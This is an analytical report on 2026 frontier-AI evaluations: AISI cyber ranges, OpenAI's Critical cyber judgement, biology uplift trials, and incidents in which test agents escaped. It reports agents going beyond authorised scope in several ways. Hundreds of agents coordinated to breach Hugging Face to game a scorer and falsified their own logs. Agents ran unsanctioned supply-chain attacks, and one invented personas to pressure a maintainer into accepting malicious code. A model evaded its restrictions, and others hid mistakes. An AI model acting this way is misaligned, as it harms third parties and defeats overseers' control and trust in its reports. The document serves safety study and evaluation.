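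GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

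AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong even though the people making it had the narrow scores, the earlier range results and detailed knowledge of the new network. This suggests that this kind of ability is hard to forecast, and that choosing better narrow tasks might not have helped much.

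Removing the planted route made the test more realistic but made partial progress harder to measure. In the earlier range, evaluators had designed the path and could count how many of its 32 steps a model completed. When a model has to find its own path, they cannot define the steps beforehand, so the headline result is closer to all or nothing. Because the success rates alone do not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, the difference between its failures and GPT-6 Astra's successes looks like a sudden leap.

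Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system watched for attacks or responded to them. This matters because runs typically last 15 or 42 hours, and a security team could have noticed something in that time. AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

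A mistake in the network's set-up also made the task easier. It gave the models access to internal services that AISI had meant to block until the models had broken into other machines. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively started from a point an attacker would normally have to reach first. The result is therefore better evidence about what these models can do inside a network than about whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

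Some departures from reality make the attack harder. The simulated company had no careless employees or neglected old systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes the network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help.

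AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the success rates measure the models' ability rather than what a customer could get the public versions to do. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A person who corrected a model's mistakes might get further than the model alone, so assisted attacks could still be dangerous even if every model failed a range.

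### Attacks outside the rules

A cyber range gives a model many possible actions, so it can expose behaviour that the evaluators were not trying to measure. In one exercise meant to measure ability, AISI asked models to break into three connected simulated networks and named several systems as off limits. AISI allowed live internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that investigators identified 19 events in which models went beyond what AISI had authorised, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this activity reached real people and organisations.

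Isolated puzzles can also reveal such behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used forbidden actions or unintended shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on flag-finding tasks. A cyber range gives a model more opportunities to misbehave, but what evaluators find also depends on whether they read the records of its actions. A success rate alone would have hidden the behaviour in both kinds of test.

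AISI then built a test specifically to look for unsanctioned attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI gave models a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so no action could affect a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

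AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the exercise to named local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target in the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it.

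The model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. Completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness, so some of the difference in percentages between Astra and the older models may reflect skill. Because a language model determines what each simulated action achieves, a completed attack is weaker evidence of real-world ability than success on an actual network of test machines.

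OpenAI had tested the same two models for similar behaviour, and they ranked in the opposite order. After its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from that evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model yet and far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope.

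Neither test let safeguards block the models, so safeguards do not explain the disagreement. But the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI checked whether a model would attack the infrastructure around a task instead of solving the task, while AISI gave the models a simulated internet with software projects and developers they could deceive. Astra may have learned to respect one kind of boundary but not the other. Whatever the cause, a developer relying only on OpenAI's test would have judged Astra the safer model, and one relying only on AISI's would have reached the opposite conclusion.

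These results support scenario testing but also show how narrow its coverage can be. A broad exercise revealed an unexpected behaviour, evaluators built a new scenario to test for it, and that scenario exposed a problem in the next model. AISI thinks it can extend this method considerably, but says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

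### How OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second condition is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise a new way to attack well-defended targets and carry out the whole attack.

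The first condition concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws, a bottleneck skill that many different attacks could use. The second is much closer to a full scenario, though it specifies no attacker or victim. A developer could therefore reach the same decision through either kind of test.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Before settling the question, OpenAI tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

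Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second set of tests from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these while producing far less text. But the first condition involves zero-days, which an attacker must discover as well as exploit, so exploiting known flaws is only a step toward meeting it.

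During the second benchmark, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This was another unplanned finding, since OpenAI had not set out to test discovery there. It was more relevant to the threshold than the benchmark score.

In more realistic assessments, experts tested Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. The browser exploits let it run commands on the underlying computer, and the operating system exploits gave an ordinary user full control. Because these were real programs with modern defences, the results are better evidence for the first condition than success on any puzzle.

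Whether these results satisfy the condition is a matter of judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also does not report how often Astra failed or how much the experts guided it. It presumably reasoned that a model able to break two such difficult targets could break many others. That is plausible, and a developer deciding on precautions has good reason not to wait until it has tested its model against every critical system.

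Outside tests point to a large but uneven improvement. The security company Irregular gave models objectives to achieve on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on challenges rated easy rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on those rated medium from 15% to 30%. Astra's failure on most medium challenges does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because an attacker can try many targets and may need only one success, but it leaves open what "many" should mean.

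OpenAI's September post describes no complete attack on an organisation, so its published case depended on the first condition. Three months later, Zero Energy supplied evidence on the second condition. The Astra models received a high-level goal, and Help Net Security reports that they devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools to reach it. The simulated target was hardened, but nobody was defending it. OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in September, without this evidence.

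## Trials with people in biology

A model can carry out a simulated cyberattack by itself, because every step happens on a computer. Making a biological weapon takes physical work, so a full scenario test in biology has to include people. Researchers give some participants a model and compare their results with those of participants without one.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign each novice to work with or without a model. Without a comparison group, they could not tell how many of the novices who used a model would have succeeded anyway. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able people all end up in one group. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the most likely cause.

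The control group usually has ordinary internet access, so the trial measures how much a new model helps people compared with the internet alone. It does not measure how much more the model helps than the models people could already use. That difference is probably smaller, and it is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release.

Researchers also choose an endpoint, the main outcome they will judge the trial by, and register it in advance so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards. An endpoint close to the real harm, such as finishing a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, is easier to translate into a level of risk. But fewer novices will reach it, so the trial needs more participants.

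A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ the rate with one. The factor 8.56 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. For those rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they calculated.

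### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. They then worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without instructions or teachers, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

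One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers still included the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, counting them as non-completers.

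The main endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
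| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, only about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The real rates were higher, partly because the same able people tended to succeed at more than one task. A model could therefore help many ordinary participants with a single task but hardly change the number who completed all three.

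The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 forecasters, whose median predictions were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. People with a strong forecasting record came closest, at 8% and 16%. These groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, developers rely on experts like these virologists to say where a novice would get stuck, which is the first step in a bottleneck assessment.

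### Reading a result with nine successes

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. If three more model users had finished, the models would have appeared to help. But the model group would have needed 13 successes, or 17% of its members, for the difference to be statistically significant, so any improvement of less than about 2.6-fold would not have been statistically significant.

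Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect a real effect, given how few people succeeded without models. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

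Doubling the success rate could matter a great deal. If many people attempt something and few succeed, it doubles the expected number of successes, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A test that would usually miss a doubling therefore cannot rule out an important effect.

The trial gives better evidence of how often novices succeed than of how much models help them. With four successes among 77 people, a standard 95% interval for the completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%. Novices like these, with these models and eight weeks to work, would very probably fail most of the time. The trial does not show whether models raised or lowered their small chance of success.

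Endpoints that more people reach provide better evidence about the models. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21. Its members also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers compared the groups on four main tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if models made no difference, four independent tests would have about a one in ten chance of producing at least one result this strong.

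The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. If that gain applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing them all would almost triple. The researchers' own estimate for the core sequence was much lower, at 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a measurement of uplift.

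### Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting

The models had already overtaken experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images. In an article on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The novices in the trial could use o3.

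Experts score only about 22% on the test, which understates their knowledge because each question presents several statements and gives credit only for identifying every correct one. If a question has five statements and a person judges each correctly 74% of the time, they will get the whole question right 22% of the time. Someone who judges each correctly 89.5% of the time will score 57%, which is what Claude Mythos Preview scored in 2026. The model may therefore be clearly better than the experts, but by less than the two-and-a-half-fold difference in scores suggests.

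Language models can help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

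The trial by Zhang and colleagues is weaker than its headline number makes it look. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The programming tasks were done by 47 people with scientific training, typically one task each. A few participants found some of the questions online. The difference between the groups is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

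The 4.16-fold gain on written tests and the 1.42-fold gain in the laboratory come from models of about the same date. The contrast is evidence of a gap between knowledge and laboratory performance, but there is no reason to expect the two ratios to match even if models were equally useful in both settings, because a ratio depends heavily on baseline performance. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect help could have raised that rate only 1.8-fold.

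### Why the scores and the laboratory disagree

One explanation is that written tests don't measure hands-on skill. A person can know that cells must stay sterile and still contaminate them. Participants in both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone demonstrate a technique.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, so the researchers had expected novices to struggle with it. Yet novices did better at it than at any other core task, and models seemed to help most with it. Assembling DNA involves more desk work, such as choosing the right fragments, and the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials for it. Model users placed their first order for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested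 the correct materials at a similar rate. At least part of the shortfall came from models answering knowledge questions incorrectly, which their high scores on written tests had not led people to expect.

Novices may also have struggled to get good answers from the models. An expert who writes a benchmark question uses the right terms and includes the relevant facts, while a novice may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the desk-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although models can interpret photographs of an experiment. However, people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether better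 use would have helped.

If this second explanation is right, the trial understates what a determined attacker could do. Participants could use the study's tools only during sessions and could not study the tasks at home. A real attacker might spend years on the work, pay for help, or learn to use the models much better. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was available for only about the last two weeks.

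The researchers also made success easier than it would be in reality. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the steps as separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one product through from start to finish. Removing these obstacles raises success rates in both groups, but it changes the measured uplift only if models help more or less with the missing parts than with the rest. For example, models might be quite useful for planning a long project but much less useful for obtaining restricted materials. According to METR's article, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

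Forecasters found the results only somewhat reassuring. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent an outbreak.

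### Trials on paper and trials with experts

The first controlled trials asked people to plan attacks or answer questions, with no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two from early 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, asked experts to judge how workable attack plans were, and found no significant difference between plans made with a model and those made without one. RAND's trial had only 15 teams. Both trials used models that are now old, with RAND's dating from the summer of 2023, so neither result is a guide to current systems.

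*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger planning trial, in which Amazon and its partners had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned with an unnamed pre-release model, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The paper does not clearly state that the assignment was random. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

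The researchers found what they called material uplift only for radiological attacks, and biology had the least uplift of the four fields. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores depend partly on specialists' guesses about what would work.

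Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks cannot predict uplift in a given field, and that evaluators must test each field separately. The same model did help more in one field than in another, and a single general score could not have shown which. However, results from one model cannot show whether uplift in each field rises as models become more capable. Uplift might rise in every field from different starting levels, and a general score would then still be useful as a warning.

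None of these results shows how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. Trained biologists already have many of the practical skills that novices lack, and they can ask models better questions and spot more of the errors. If novices are limited by a lack of skill, models could become dangerously helpful to experts first, and a trial with novices would detect the danger late. METR points out that trials with experts are harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, there is no standard measure of success at something new, and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight.

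Some trials with experts have involved only written work. Anthropic ran two such uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios, with PhD-level biologists among the participants. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's report, reports that the protocols of people using Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the catastrophic scenarios trial no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

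Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 48% for Opus 4.6 to 57% for Mythos Preview, and people using Mythos Preview made fewer critical failures than those using Opus 4.6. But people using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those using its predecessor. Trials with people may be too imprecise to rank models that are close in ability, even when every participant receives a score. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as experts on the written test, but the people it helped still could not write a complete protocol.

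### Cost and delay

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and another set of biology questions, LAB-Bench, $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a question set on each new model for very little, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts. At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 700 people, enough to detect a doubling reliably, would cost $8.7 million. The true figure might be lower because some set-up costs would not grow with the number of participants.

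METR considers staff and time bigger obstacles than money. A team of four took more than a year to organise the trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last session. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial like this one.

Smaller trials fit that schedule better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, although OpenAI ran one in 2024. Trials this small can detect only large differences, and a written plan is a less direct measure than laboratory work.

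METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers continue to run benchmarks on each new model. Testing several models in one trial would spread the cost of recruiting and equipping people. But two trials are not enough to establish a reliable relationship between scores and laboratory success. The laboratory results may also change slowly. In the follow-up survey, the median forecast was that 7% of novices would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. A trial of the original size would probably find no significant effect in either year.

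Waiting for a trial is reasonable only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards later and may accept a few months of somewhat higher risk, but it cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them. Even for models a company still controls, METR advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

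## What the incidents of 2026 show about untested situations

Evaluators can only estimate how well their tests cover threats they didn't list, until something happens that no test simulated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed such an event. During cybersecurity tests, models had attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people without a criminal directing them.

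### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The research model did most of what followed. Each agent was a separate copy of a model working on its own task, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they took full control of at least one of the platform's machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

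OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

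Many of these agents were told to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, no such check existed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications of this kind.

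OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The investigators' account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. It is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning, but the investigators had to rely on AI tools to read much of this material, and they say these tools are often unreliable.

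### Anthropic's review and AISI's runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One of the three organisations was a security company that Claude Mythos 5 had neither targeted nor identified. Something the model published online ran on 15 real systems, including one of the company's.

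In AISI's exercise with live internet access, models took 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI's *Incident Report* records these in 10 of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people online to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

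Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left behind, so the share of runs affected is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would misbehave. That share was about one run in 12 for AISI and one in 23,500 for Anthropic. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted every unsanctioned action, while Anthropic searched a much more varied set of runs and counted only breaches. A rate measured in one situation is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

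### Harm, situation and ability

How far these events count against scenario tests depends on what the evaluators had failed to list.

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the type of harm on the evaluators' list? | Yes, cyberattack | Yes, cyberattack | Yes for cyberattack, but AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people |
| Was the situation on it? | In part: OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but tested whether they would attack only afterwards | Apparently not | In part: AISI had accepted the risk for weaker models |
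| Had earlier measurements shown the ability? | Probably for attacking networks, not for cooperating on this scale | Yes, the attacks were basic | Yes for cyberattack, less clearly for deception |

All three organisations were running these tests because they already considered cyberattacks a serious danger. The intrusion also resembles one of the conditions for OpenAI's Critical threshold, that a model can carry out a whole attack.

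The evaluators had not prepared for an attack by their own agent. Nobody involved wished to cause harm, and the attack happened during the kind of test that developers use to decide on precautions. OpenAI now says organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Anthropic draws a similar lesson about its tests, which had seemed low-risk because everything inside them was fictional.

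Still, whether a situation counts as listed depends on how broadly the list is worded. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had considered whether a model might sabotage its developers or spread outside anyone's control. "A model acts outside its limits during internal use" would cover all three events, and people had worried about that for years, but it is too vague to turn into a test. A specific scenario, in which hundreds of agents attack a dataset platform to find out how their exam is being marked, would have seemed a strange test to fund.

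OpenAI calls the intrusion "an outlier scenario", produced by an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own figures suggest that the impossible tasks were a fairly predictable factor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Evaluators can easily include impossible tasks in a scenario test once they suspect that such tasks matter. AISI also thinks difficulty contributed to its case, though some of its agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

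By April, AISI's cyber ranges had shown that a model could complete an attack on a simulated company network. Those ranges are scenario tests, so general scores were not the only source of warning. In June, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. That failure was probably a better warning of what happened in July than a reliable time horizon would have been, since the agents at Hugging Face were also trying to cheat.

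The research model is harder to assess because Wijk and colleagues could not run it themselves. They also believe the agents together reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time. Measuring the time horizon of one agent at a time would not have shown what the agents could do together.

### Failures on ordinary tasks

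OpenAI had also seen a model exceed its instructions during everyday work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for long-running tasks, but does not say it was the one behind the intrusion. Staff told this model to post the results of an experiment only to an internal chat service. The experiment's public instructions asked participants to publish their results on a website, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and published the results there.

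OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that scenario tests work well once someone knows which situation to test. But OpenAI was evaluating its own fix, and the new tests covered failures that had already happened.

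In September OpenAI published six more cases, including models that hid mistakes from users and models that wrote instructions for future versions of themselves, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Indian Express describes one case from October 2025 in which a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents meant to use only local files put those files on the public internet to share them with each other.

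Uploading a file requires no dangerous ability. Models had been able to do it for a long time, so neither a time-horizon measurement nor a cyber range test would have identified these models as a new risk. The damage was slight, but as in the larger incidents, a model met an obstacle and went beyond its instructions to get around it.

### Which failures come to light

Outsiders know about most of these events because a company or institute chose to describe them. OpenAI says that its six reports are not a full account and do not show how often models misbehave. The Business Times notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one such case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki.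 OpenAI had known about the episode, and later said it had not disclosed it because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

The models' own behaviour also affects which failures people notice. As thezvi points out, some models left their restricted environments to announce that they had finished a task, which made the escapes obvious. If models also escape for other reasons, those escapes may go unnoticed.

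The independent investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. This investigation did not cover that question, which is the most relevant to untested situations.

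The cases are too few and too closely related to show how often a model does something its evaluators never thought to test. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in two of the three main cases, and all three involved cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents, so the problem extends beyond two companies.

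Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, staff looked into similar activity after a monitoring alert and decided the test could continue. OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand the wider implications, but accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

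Nobody has published a count of the alerts that looked just as worrying but were not followed by an incident. Claims that a test would have given warning have the same problem, because incidents supply only the cases in which something went wrong. Apollo Research could count both misses and false alarms in its study of scheming because it had results for every model, including those that did not scheme. A general score high enough to trigger a warning about OpenAI's research model would probably have triggered warnings about several other leading models too, without showing which of them would cause trouble or when.

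### Would broader tests have helped?

OpenAI comes closest to arguing for precursor tests when it writes, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It attributes its long-running model's failures to persistence, a general trait that is useful in ordinary work. But it proposes limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause, rather than more tests of general ability.

One could infer from OpenAI's account that tests of general ability gave better warning than lists of specific threats. Nobody had listed an attack on Hugging Face by agents under test as a threat scenario, but rising time horizons had shown that agents could sustain a long effort towards almost any goal. OpenAI's data partly support this inference, since agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the others. However, a time horizon measures how long a task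 a model can complete, not whether it will keep trying when it cannot complete one.

The opposing view is that the failure had another cause, because evaluators had already listed cyberattacks and knew that models could carry them out. Anthropic mainly blames the test arrangements. It considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had some reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. OpenAI stresses that its tests ran without the safeguards used on its public products, and that those safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. In preliminary experiments, putting a model in the set-up that customers use could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. A model has the same underlying ability in both set-ups, so a test of ability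 could not have predicted that difference.

Missing safeguards do not explain why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. This suggests a problem with the agents' inclinations, which neither a time horizon nor an ordinary cyber range is built to measure.

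Anthropic's explanation is also weakest for the oldest of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real but continued the attack. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. If newer models are also more capable, though, ranking the three by general ability would have marked the best-behaved one as the most concerning.

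The second view explains these events better. OpenAI could not have learned from a higher general score that impossible tasks were dangerous, nor could Anthropic have learned from one that its test environment was connected to the internet. But AISI's account suggests that general scores could have had a more modest use. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If evaluators had to re-examine such decisions whenever general ability rose by a set amount, nobody would need to foresee the particular accident. OpenAI is in a similar position with its whole safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. It began rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

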